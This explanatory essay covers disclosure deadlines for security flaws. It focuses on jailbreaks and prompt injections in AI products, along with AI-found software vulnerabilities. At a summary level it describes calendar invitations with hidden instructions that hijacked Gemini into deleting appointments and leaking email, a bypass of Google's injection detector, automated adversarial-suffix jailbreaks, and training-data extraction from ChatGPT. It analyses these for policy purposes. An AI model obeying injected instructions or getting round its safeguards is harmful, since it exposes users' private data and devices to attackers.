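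MedSec argued in its defence that St. Jude had neglected security for years and would have stalled. That may be true, but a 90-day deadline starting on the same day would have ended on 23 November. If the fix had still taken until January, patients would have lived with a public, unfixed flaw for 47 days instead of 137. Muddy Waters withheld the technical details, which reduced the danger, but patients still had few good options because they could not switch off their pacemakers while waiting for an update.

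On 13 March 2018 CTS Labs, an Israeli security company, announced 13 flaws in AMD's processors and related chips after giving AMD about a day's notice. It published them on a dedicated website, with names such as Ryzenfall, and stated in a disclaimer that it might have an economic interest in the companies it wrote about. Within hours Viceroy Research, a short seller, published a report arguing that AMD's shares were worth nothing. It is not publicly known whether CTS made money from the announcement.

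Here too the flaws were real. Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits, had tested them for a fee before publication. AMD confirmed them a week later and promised fixes. But an attacker needed administrator access to the computer, so the danger was far smaller than Viceroy claimed, and AMD's share price hardly moved. Intel's shares had fallen by as much as 3.8 percent when the Meltdown story broke, according to a news report quoted by Tsai (2018), although no short seller had campaigned against the company.

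CTS's technology chief, Ilia Luk-Zilberman, defended the short notice in an open letter. He argued that private deadlines leave customers unaware of a risk for months, and that whoever finds a flaw should tell the vendor and the public on the same day but withhold the technical details until there is a fix. Project Zero now makes a similar announcement about a week after it reports a flaw, but doesn't say what an attacker could do with the flaw, which an investor would want to know.

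## Reports of jailbreaks and flaws in AI products

AMD took a week to confirm the flaws in its chips and promise fixes. An AI company that receives a report of a jailbreak may not count it as a vulnerability, and a company that does may be unable to promise a complete fix.

### Why software deadlines fit AI products badly

Project Zero's extra 30 days for installing a fix don't help users of hosted chatbots, who have nothing to install. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract private data from the assistant without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, according to Information Security Buzz. A vendor can add a filter to a hosted model within hours, so even the first 90 days are far too long for some flaws.

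Ninety days may be too short for other flaws, because the vendor has to retrain the model, and even that may not work. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, says in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that a fix can be a filter on a model's inputs or outputs, stricter standing instructions, or a change to how the system retrieves documents. But it may keep a case open if a simple rewording gets past the fix. Some jailbreaks would never count as fixed by that standard, so only the deadline could determine when to publish. Mindgard gives its deadline as 90 days in one part of the policy and 30 in another. HiddenLayer, another AI security company, allows 60 days in its *Responsible disclosure policy*.

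People in the field disagree about how much a vendor can do about jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods let them block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also cite research by one of them that used simple, already public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. If a model has hundreds of such jailbreaks, keeping one secret until the vendor fixes it protects almost nobody, unless the vendor uses it to block many of the others.

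A model's answers to the same prompt also vary. A finder may get a forbidden answer on one attempt in ten, while the vendor's staff try the prompt a few times and see only refusals. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the study of vendors' policies, found five policies that cited poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding some AI reports.

When one jailbreak works on several companies' models, the finder has a problem like Dan Kaminsky's with DNS, because a leak from one company exposes the rest. However, an AI company can add a filter to its own servers early without revealing much, since outsiders can't download the filter the way anyone could read OpenBSD's early patch for KRACK.

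### The 2023 cases

Most early jailbreaks were prompts written by hand. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues automated the work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used open models, whose internals anyone can inspect, to search for strings of text that would make a model more likely to comply when added to a harmful request. The search favoured strings that worked on many requests and on several models at once. Some of these strings also worked on closed models, whose internals the researchers could not inspect. The attack succeeded up to 84 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 percent against Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1 percent against Anthropic's Claude.

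Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They also released their code. A company could block the strings in the paper, but anyone with the code could search for new ones, so more notice would have helped only if the companies could defend against the whole method. Zou and colleagues pointed out that researchers had studied similar attacks on image-recognition systems for years, but almost nobody used the best defences because they were slow and made the systems less accurate. This gives a reason to doubt that the companies could have built such a defence, which weakens the case for a long wait. However, publishing the code did give the attack to people who couldn't have built it.

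A few months later, two of the same researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, led a team that applied an ordinary software disclosure deadline to a flaw in ChatGPT. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed how to make the chatbot repeat text it had memorised in training, some of which could be private. The team recovered more than 10,000 examples for about $200. They discovered the flaw on 11 July, told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days after the report and 140 days after the discovery.

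By early August, several other people had found the same trick, and at least one had posted it on Twitter. None of them realised that the strange output was training data. So the method was public before OpenAI received the report, and for the next 90 days the researchers were mainly keeping its significance secret. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent a year, the chance of someone else finding a given flaw within a month is about half a percent. One case can't overturn that estimate, but it was based on other software, and flaws in a chatbot with millions of curious users may well be rediscovered more often.

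HiddenLayer's 60-day deadline starts when HiddenLayer discovers or hears of a flaw. Under that rule, the paper would have come out on 9 September, ten days after OpenAI heard about the problem. A deadline that starts at discovery gives the finder a strong reason to report the flaw at once, whereas a finder whose deadline starts with the report can take seven weeks to send it.

### The public test at DEF CON 31

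In August 2023 AI companies let thousands of conference visitors attack their models, on condition that the models were anonymous and the results stayed private until six months after the conference. The AI Village, the DEF CON community that ran the test, describes the negotiations in its *Generative Red Team Recap*. Some companies had shown interest in 2022 but lost it after ChatGPT came out and people posted thousands of its bad answers on social media. The organisers offered to coordinate disclosure, but the companies' lawyers and communications staff assumed they were just more critics. The AI Village cancelled the event in January 2023 and revived it that spring with help from the White House.

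OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reports that 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models over two and a half days. The organisers locked down the laptops participants used, partly to discourage them from ignoring the disclosure process. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a White House post from later that month, Mislove (2023) wrote that the companies would get the data to improve their models and that a full public report would follow. A news story carried by Fortune (2023) gave the report's expected date as about February. The report came out on 3 April 2024, 234 days after the conference and seven weeks after the six months ended.

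Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reports that participants got a model to break its rules or reveal something it shouldn't in 2,702 conversations, or 15.5 percent. The methods that worked best looked like ordinary use, such as asking for a story or a poem. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions failed all 580 times.

The eight months of secrecy seem to have done little for security. People had been swapping role-play prompts online since ChatGPT came out, and a company can't issue a patch that stops people from asking for a story. The secrecy did help the companies' reputations, as did the lack of vendor labels on the published conversations. Even in April, nobody outside could tell whose model had done worst. Employees of Cohere and Google, which had both supplied models, helped write the report, though they described the analysis as independent.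 However, the companies had already backed out once, and without secrecy and anonymity there would probably have been no test and no public data.

The AI Village tried again in 2024 with a more willing partner, the Allen Institute for AI, whose OLMo model is open. *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* promised that all the data would be made public shortly after the conference. It also asked for more than a single bad answer, which can show a tester where to look but is little evidence of how often a model fails. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 people took part, and a panel from the model's own safety programme paid those who showed that a problem needed to be disclosed in the model's documentation.

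That approach depends on the vendor having written down what the model is supposed to do. DEF CON's almanack on the 2024 conference, as quoted in Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*, criticized this documentation as fragmented and concluded that public testing of an AI model "is not possible" for that reason. The conclusion is too strong, since such a test had just taken place at the conference the almanack covers. But a finder does need to point to a written rule before a vendor will agree that a model has broken it.

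### Dates from 2025 and 2026

The cases below include flaws in AI assistants and coding tools, one in the software that runs AI models, and a jailbreak.

| Finding | Reported | Fixed | Published | Nearest event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Microsoft's monthly updates, 10 June |
| Calendar invitations that took over Google's Gemini | 22 February 2025 | By June 2025 | 6 August 2025 | First day of Black Hat talks |
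| Commands run without permission in Cursor | May 2025 | Option to turn the feature off, date unclear | 6 August 2025 | Black Hat talk that day |
| Nvidia Container Toolkit | Before the July advisory | July 2025 | July 2025, with a talk in August | Black Hat, August |
| Second calendar attack on Gemini | By January 2026 | By January 2026 | January 2026 | None apparent |
| Universal jailbreak of a SpaceXAI model | October 2025 | No known fix | 3 August 2026, without the method | Black Hat talks, from 5 August |

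Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (Willison, 2025), so a 90-day deadline would have expired by 1 May at the latest, around the time of the fix or before it. *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that Microsoft published its advisory the day after its June updates and then added the flaw to that month's list. Administrators use that list to see what they need to install, but the EchoLeak fix required no action from them. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in May and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it, so its customers lost little by hearing about it in June. Makers of similar assistants had more to gain from an earlier date, because they could have checked their own products. Willison describes EchoLeak as a variant of attacks already seen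 in a dozen products.

The Gemini attack began with a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. Its discoverers, Nassi, Cohen and Yair, say its effects include deleting appointments, stealing emails, locating the user, and opening the windows or turning on the boiler in a connected home. According to dates given by the blog Phantom Corgi, 90 days from the report to Google would have ended on 23 May, but SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, published on the first day of Black Hat's talks. That was 165 days after the report and at least five weeks after Google had put defences in place.

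Those defences reduced the danger from mostly high or critical to between very low and medium, by the researchers' own assessment in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, 2025). Five months later another security company, Miggo, got past them. Its instructions looked harmless enough to escape the separate model Google runs to detect malicious prompts, and the attack could leak private information through the description of a calendar event. Google then added more defences, according to Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026). "Fixed" in the table therefore means that the vendor had blocked the attacks it knew about. SafeBreach could not have published in August if it had waited for a fix that nobody could get around. Miggo knew of the earlier report, which may have helped it find the new attack and could have helped a criminal in the same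 way.

The conference talk was probably most useful to people who used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Nvidia researchers found that a setting let the agent run commands on a user's computer without asking. Cursor's maker responded by letting users turn the setting off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (2025). This only protects users who know to turn it off, so the fix depended partly on publicity.

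Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which many cloud companies use to run AI models, had a flaw that the security company Wiz believed could expose customers' data and models in 37 percent of cloud environments. Cloud companies have to install the fix themselves, and Nvidia's July advisory gave them some weeks to do so before Wiz explained the flaw at Black Hat, much as Project Zero's extra 30 days would have.

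The SpaceXAI case had the longest wait between report and publication. Barton-Cooper emailed the company in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced, among other things, guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave made the episode public at least 276 days later, two days before the Black Hat talks began, though the timing may be a coincidence.

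The August dates in the table are weak evidence of how often finders hold AI findings for a conference, since two of the cases are included because a reporter wrote about Black Hat. But other finders have made similar choices. Zenity presented AgentFlayer, a set of attacks on AI assistants, at Black Hat in 2025. HiddenLayer published Policy Puppetry, a jailbreak technique that worked on several companies' models, on 24 April that year, four days before the RSAC trade conference. Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, published a series of flaws throughout August 2025 as his own event, the "Month of AI Bugs".

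### What vendors agree to hear about

People who find a flaw can agree on a publication date with a vendor only if the vendor accepts their report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that 64 percent of 264 AI vendors had a channel for security reports and 18 percent mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Among companies that make models, 48 percent mentioned them. The policies that mention AI differ a lot in which reports they accept.

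| Type of report | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination, or confident false answers | 1 | 6 |

Vendors readily accept reports of harms familiar from ordinary software, such as one customer reading another's data. But only 5 percent of all the vendors accept reports about harmful content from a model, although discrimination, toxic content and misinformation make up 41 percent of the publicly reported AI incidents in the study.

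Policies also lag behind research, according to the study. Academics were asking in 2006 whether machine learning could be secure, but the first vendor policy to mention AI came in December 2018, when the travel company Tripadvisor excluded its AI systems from its programme. Comparing first mentions is a crude measure, because a vendor can accept an AI flaw under general rules. Cursor, for example, patched a prompt injection flaw although its policy didn't mention AI. Still, a finder planning a publication date would like to know in advance whether a vendor accepts AI flaws. Of the policies that mention AI, 65 percent commit the vendor to responding within a stated time, compared with 31 percent of the rest.

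Google excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only "a user's own session" and may be infeasible to prevent completely. If someone talks a chatbot into swearing, nobody else is affected and there is little to report, but the first reason fails when the answer helps the user attack other people. Complete prevention may be infeasible in much of computer security too, and a partial defence still makes an attacker's work harder.

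Google takes reports of jailbreaks through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this route and found that they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but couldn't describe the method that produced it. They got no acknowledgement, and this route gives finders no way to negotiate a publication date.

### Bounties that forbid publication

OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties, which pay people for finding jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants need the company's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic forbids them to reveal a jailbreak without its express consent, even after it has fixed the problem. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

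Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, object that such secrecy has no end date. A disclosure embargo in software usually lasts a few months, and the finder can tell other affected companies in the meantime. These NDAs leave it unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness. Governments and the public also can't learn how often safeguards fail or how long repairs take. The companies judge the severity of each report themselves, often by criteria they don't publish, and they have a reason to understate it because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing.

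The case for an NDA is strongest for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons. If a working jailbreak gets out, people can collect dangerous instructions before the company reacts, and a later fix won't take those instructions back. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. But they would let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and would also let them tell governments and other affected companies. Even a general description can reveal a lot, as The Register showed when it inferred much of KRACK from a paper's title and an old slide. That risk justifies reviewing descriptions before publication, but not permanent silence about whether a jailbreak existed.

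Anthropic has a more open arrangement for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing an NDA, can tell other vendors, and can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. It set up the programme after an alleged jailbreak of this kind reportedly led the US government to suspend access to the model within days of its launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks more openly than biological ones. The difference in danger is at least as good an explanation, since software owners can patch the flaws a cyberattack would use, but no comparable fix protects a population from a biological attack. If finders need Anthropic's agreement on the publication date, they have less power over a slow response than Project Zero, which sets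 a fixed deadline.

The two writers also suggest that some companies ignore reports because they fear lawsuits, in which a written record that the company knew of a danger could help prove negligence. That would explain SpaceXAI's automated reply, but it is also possible that nobody reads the inbox.

### One report for several companies

A finder whose jailbreak works on five companies' models has to find each company's reporting channel, if one exists, and fill in a separate form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Nine allowed public disclosure and three let the finder remain anonymous. People who receive reports told the researchers that, to decide what to handle first, they need to know whether a finder has already published or is about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked about this on their forms.

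FLARE-AI is the same team's attempt at a single form for reporting flaws. The finder answers at least six questions and chooses who should receive the report. If the report names a model, the system suggests its developer and relevant coordinators and incident databases. It then sends the same report to all the chosen recipients. By default it stores nothing, partly because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the tool came out in July 2026 and can send reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process.

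The link to CERT/CC could matter most for when flaws become public. If CERT/CC applied its 45-day disclosure rule for software to jailbreaks, no company could keep one secret indefinitely by failing to respond. But FLARE-AI itself doesn't set a deadline, AI companies don't have to act on the reports it sends them, and nobody has yet measured whether it gets flaws fixed sooner. Sending reports to more recipients also increases the risk of a leak.

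Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further, with an independent clearinghouse that would judge each jailbreak, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, and help the finder publish after a limited embargo. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already does part of this. It has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information about such weaknesses, though outsiders can't see how much they share.

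### Whether closed channels push finders into public

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, finders who dislike the NDAs can either keep their work secret or publish it on X, and many publish. They point to the response on the forum Hacker News when OpenAI announced a biology bounty for its GPT-5.5 model. Most commenters were critical, and one wrote that the work suited them but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". These comments show irritation, but not that it led anyone to post a jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues have a simpler explanation for at least some of the posts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports. If that is the main cause, advertising the existing channels might help as much as dropping the NDAs.

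The timing is also evidence against NDAs being the original reason people posted jailbreaks publicly. People were posting them in large numbers within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, before most vendors had any policy on jailbreaks. The AI Village's account of its negotiations suggests that these posts also made companies wary of outside testers. Public posts may have led to closed channels, which then led to more public posts.

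There is less reason to think that closed reporting channels lead people to present at conferences. The researchers who found the Gemini, Cursor and Nvidia flaws all got a response from the vendor and still spoke or published at Black Hat. A talk earns them the same reputation however helpful the vendor was. Barton-Cooper got no useful response from SpaceXAI, and he published a complaint about the process but not the jailbreak itself.

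Some findings never become public. Tom Bonner of HiddenLayer said in a story Fortune carried in 2023 that companies were hiding serious attacks on AI systems because no regulation prevented them from doing so. Jailbreaks that finders submit under an NDA also stay private, so counting posts on X would overstate the share of finders who go public.

Anthropic could now provide better evidence on whether closed reporting channels drive people to social media, because it runs an open channel for cyber jailbreaks and a closed one for biological ones. If they do, the share of cyber jailbreaks that appear on social media before Anthropic receives a report should have fallen since the open channel began, while the share of biological ones should have stayed about the same. Security researchers are more used to publishing than biologists, and the biology programme pays, so the change over time would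 be more informative than a comparison of the two channels. Anthropic would have to publish the dates it received the reports.

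## Flaws found by AI and the shrinking value of secrecy

A jailbreak is a flaw in an AI model, but AI models also find flaws in ordinary software. Some maintainers now get so many reports of such flaws that they no longer see the point of keeping the flaws secret.

If one person found a flaw by asking a model to look for vulnerabilities in a program, someone else can ask the same model to do the same, so the flaw may not stay secret until the fix is ready. Once the fix is out, a model can also use it to work out what the flaw was, which leaves users less time to install the update.

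### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

Suppose other people find a given flaw at a constant rate of λ per day. The chance that nobody finds it in a very short time dt is 1 − λdt, and multiplying those chances together over T days gives exp(−λT). The chance that at least one other person finds it during the wait is therefore:

1 − exp(−λT)

Researchers usually report rediscovery as a yearly probability p, which converts to a daily rate of λ = −ln(1 − p)/365. The research institute RAND put p at 5.7 percent for privately held vulnerabilities, and Herr, Schneier and Morris gave a range that goes up to 20 percent. Both estimates predate current AI models. The last row of the table shows what would happen under the assumption that half of all flaws found by AI are found again within 30 days.

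| Rediscovery rate | 14-day wait | 30-day wait | 90-day wait | 95-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 20% a year | 0.9% | 1.8% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Half within 30 days | 28% | 50% | 88% | 89% |

In the earlier example, a finder waits an extra 95 days to present a flaw at an August talk. At the old rates, there is a small risk that someone else will find the flaw during that wait, but at the assumed rate someone almost certainly will.

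The rate is unlikely to be constant, since it probably jumps when a company releases a better model or when a story like Heartbleed prompts people to look in the same place. It also depends on how many people are looking, because the rates of independent finders add up. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people scan the same program and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw on a given day. Then λ is 0.2 per day, and the flaw will probably have a second finder within four days. An average rate can also mislead, because a flaw that any model spots on its first attempt may have a second finder in a week, while one that needs a specialist may not have one for years.

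Nobody seems to have published a measured rate of vulnerability rediscovery for 2026. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve, but gives no figure. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic staff used that model to look for flaws. They ran many copies of it on each program with much the same one-paragraph prompt, but told each copy to concentrate on a different file, so they were less likely to "find the same bug hundreds of times". This suggests that repeated runs of one model tend to find the same flaws, at least when nobody directs them to different parts of the program.

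Vendors could estimate how often different people find the same flaw by counting how many flaws a second person reports before the fix is out. That count would be too low, because criminals who find a flaw don't report it.

### From fix to working exploit

An attacker who compares a program before and after a security fix can see which lines changed, and usually where the flaw was. Turning that knowledge into an exploit used to take an expert days or weeks. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. The model picked out 40 as potentially exploitable. For each, it tried to write an exploit that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. In another test, the model wrote 181 working exploits for flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox. Anthropic's earlier model,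 Opus 4.6, had written two in several hundred attempts.

The tests show what an attacker with such a model could do, but the two kernel exploits the researchers describe in detail need a permission that most well-secured machines don't grant. Lbath and colleagues found no speed-up in real attacks, but they measure time from the CVE record, so they could miss a speed-up if attackers start from a patch released before it.

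Cohttp is a library for building web servers in the OCaml programming language. People reportedly started probing for a flaw in it within minutes of the fix appearing. OCaml's *OSEC-2026-16* (2026) lists the affected functions, which turn a web request into the name of a file on the server, and gives 6.3.0 as the first safe version. The probing shows that somebody noticed the fix, but not that they broke into anything.

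Project Zero has changed its disclosure rules on the assumption that a flaw is no longer secret once its patch is released. On 13 November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days it had allowed for installing a fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls it a reasonable though imperfect model to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as it is patched, and argues that the extra days gave users a false sense of secrecy. The team now publishes details of each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The deadline is 90 days for now, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028.

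| Vendor's fix | Details under the 2021 rule | At 90 days | At 60 days | At 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 80 | Day 110 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

Until 2028, the details of a quickly fixed flaw will come out later than they used to. This is odd if attackers can work out the flaw from a patch released on day 20, because mainly defenders will lack the explanation for the next 70 days. Vendors can ask Project Zero to publish sooner, but those who dislike publicity probably won't. The main reason for the simpler rule seems to be workload. In some products, Project Zero used to find a few vulnerabilities a year and now finds several a week, so it can't keep negotiating with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

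Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly cutting its disclosure deadline to 30 days could do harm in three ways. Attackers would find out about unfixed flaws while vendors were still learning to work faster. Engineers would fix flaws with a deadline before worse flaws without one. And a vendor that knew it could never meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero accepted enough of this to phase in the change over more than a year. The second objection is the hardest to answer, since Project Zero has long understood that some vendors put its reports ahead of other people's.

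### The debate on oss-security

Open-source maintainers had been arguing about the same problem since the spring. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote to the public mailing list oss-security on 28 April 2026 about a flood of reports from people using language models. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw a language model had found, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo.

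Stanley worried that AI companies train new models on what users type, so if a maintainer asks a chatbot to help fix a secret flaw, the next model might learn about it. Stanley also worried that someone else would run the same search.

The first worry turned out to be the weaker one. Greg Dahlman (2026) pointed out in the same thread that the private lists where Linux distributors share unfixed flaws allow at most 14 days of secrecy, far less than the time it takes to train a large model. He thought even 90 days was probably too short for this to be the main concern. Stanley followed up the next day with an estimate from colleagues that new data takes about six months to reach the public models, though he didn't trust that to stay true.

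The second worry got much more support. Jacob Bachmeyer replied that people should treat flaws found by language models as "already publicly known". Willy Tarreau (2026), who maintains stable versions of the Linux kernel, agreed, and said he had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier. He now removes unneeded details from the description of a fix, merges the fix and issues a release. In his view, users are exposed for as long as maintainers hold back a fix, because anyone else may happen to find the same problem. Clemens Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, said his team was receiving duplicate reports of the same flaw from independent groups that used language models, before the embargo had ended.

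Lang gave no numbers, so it isn't clear whether this happened to one flaw in five or one in fifty. Even so, duplicates within an embargo should be rare under the old rates. At 5.7 percent a year, a team that handled 100 flaws under 14-day embargoes would expect about one duplicate in every four or five such batches.

Dahlman mainly objected that flaws found by AI are not all alike. Someone might have found one by running a small free model on a home computer, or Anthropic might have spent tens of thousands of dollars to find it, in which case few people would repeat the search by chance. One of Stanley's colleagues similarly said that public AI services are slow and expensive, and that someone with enough time and money could always find any vulnerability. Tarreau thought persistence mattered more than the size of the model, because a determined attacker can run a small model several times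 and help it search further.

The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues report finding was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and the full set of a thousand runs cost almost $20,000. A hobbyist probably wouldn't pay that, but a ransomware gang or an intelligence agency easily could, and more people will be able to as models get cheaper.

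Dahlman also argued that dropping an embargo doesn't get a flaw fixed any sooner. Publishing unfixed flaws turns each one into an emergency, and maintainers lose time switching between them. Stanley's projects, by contrast, had so many private reports that handling them in secret was causing accidents, and embargoes were breaking before fixes were ready. If the reports were public from the start, more of the community could help. Both could be right about their own projects, since a big project with many volunteers gains more from openness than a library with one tired maintainer.

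Stanley settled on a compromise. He would keep reminding colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary, and to be careful about using public AI services when an embargo was necessary. By 20 May, Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle had named the Linux kernel and three widely used DNS servers, BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, as projects whose maintainers seemed to share Stanley's original, stronger view.

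### The Linux kernel's new rule

The kernel's private security list exists for urgent flaws that threaten many users. In early May 2026, Tarreau proposed new guidance on what belonged there, because automated tools were producing security reports that were mostly about ordinary bugs. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, suggested the simpler rule that any security bug found by AI "is public". Tarreau, who quoted Torvalds's message in his reply of 6 May, thought this would help the security team a lot, though he had a reservation.

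Under current Linux kernel documentation, people who used AI to find a bug "must treat it as public" and should send it straight to the developers responsible for that part of the kernel. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines* explains that several researchers may find the same flaw at once, and that finders should not post exploit code publicly. Withholding the code gives users a little protection, but not much if a model can write the exploit from a description.

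Torvalds also had a practical reason, which was that people on a private list can't see what others have reported, so maintainers spend their time telling finders about fixes merged weeks ago. Tom's Hardware quotes him as writing that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret". A flaw that one person has found with an expensive model may well be unknown to everyone else, so this can't be literally true. It makes more sense as a rule for a swamped mailing list, where nobody has time to work out which flaws are still secret.

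The rule disadvantages some users more than others. People who run the newest kernel can get a fix soon after a developer writes it. Most people get Linux from a distributor or a device maker, who has to test and package the fix first. Under a disclosure embargo, the distributor could start that work before attackers knew about the flaw. One participant in the oss-security thread wondered whether projects would give up separate releases and have everyone run the latest code. Tarreau thought that would cause more problems than it solved, because developers need somewhere to take risks without breaking their users' systems.

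Meanwhile, some of the largest companies were still working together to keep flaws secret before disclosure. On 25 June, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a shared security response team for critical open-source projects. *Policy Pulse* reports that its roughly 20 founding members, among them Google, Microsoft, Red Hat, OpenAI and Anthropic, would follow a single process for coordinated disclosure.

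### How Anthropic handled Mythos Preview's findings

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the aim as giving defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available. Restricting the model keeps λ in the formula low for flaws that only this model can find, because fewer people can use it to look for them. The benefit ends once a competitor releases a model that is just as good. Anthropic widened access to the model's successor in August.

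At first the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that some had asked for this, partly because they feared attackers would target them if their involvement became known. Lawmakers and others complained that smaller organisations were missing out on the findings. In May, Anthropic let partners share what they found with maintainers, industry groups and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure standards.

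For some of the flaws it finds itself, Anthropic pays outside security firms to check the model's reports before they go to maintainers. This avoids burying volunteers in false alarms, but it is slow, and Anthropic has sent most of its reports directly, without that check. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
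| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers, of the 5,087 reported | 3,635 |
| Fixed, of the 5,087 reported | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, though some of the reports were only days old. Even at RAND's old rate of 5.7 percent a year, other people would be expected to find about 73 of 5,087 flaws during a 90-day wait. At 20 percent a year, the number would be about 270.

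The wait before a flaw is reported is also a problem, because someone else can find the flaw in that time. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws they haven't yet had the capacity to report. No disclosure deadline applies to those flaws yet, and the people who could fix them don't know about them. A shorter deadline doesn't reduce this wait, and may lengthen it if staff have to spend more time on the reports they have already sent.

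On 16 November, three days after Project Zero's change, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines of its own for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027.

| Step | Days until the end of 2026 | Days from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a critical or high-severity flaw | 90 | 30 |
| Publication of any other flaw | 90 | 45 |
| Turning to an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 | 15 |
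| Full technical details after a patch | 45 | 30 |
| Publication of a flaw already under attack | 7 | 7 |

Under the formula, cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 offsets a threefold rise in the rate of rediscovery. If the rate started at 5.7 percent a year, the new deadline restores the old level of risk only if the rate is now about 16 percent, which is within the range of estimates made before AI. If half of these flaws got a second finder within 30 days, the chance of rediscovery before the new deadline would still be 50 percent. A 30-day deadline is therefore a moderate response that makes sense if rediscovery has become several times more common, but it is much too long if Bachmeyer is right that these flaws are effectively public.

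Anthropic and Project Zero agree that 90 days is too long but disagree about whether to withhold details after a patch. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details, a delay that Project Zero has just abandoned as meaningless. But Anthropic's own researchers have called a patch "a roadmap to the bug", and Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* lists closing the patch gap as the first thing to do, because models are good at recognising flaws that vendors have already patched elsewhere. The 30 days may still stop attackers who have no capable model, or who can't get one to help them.

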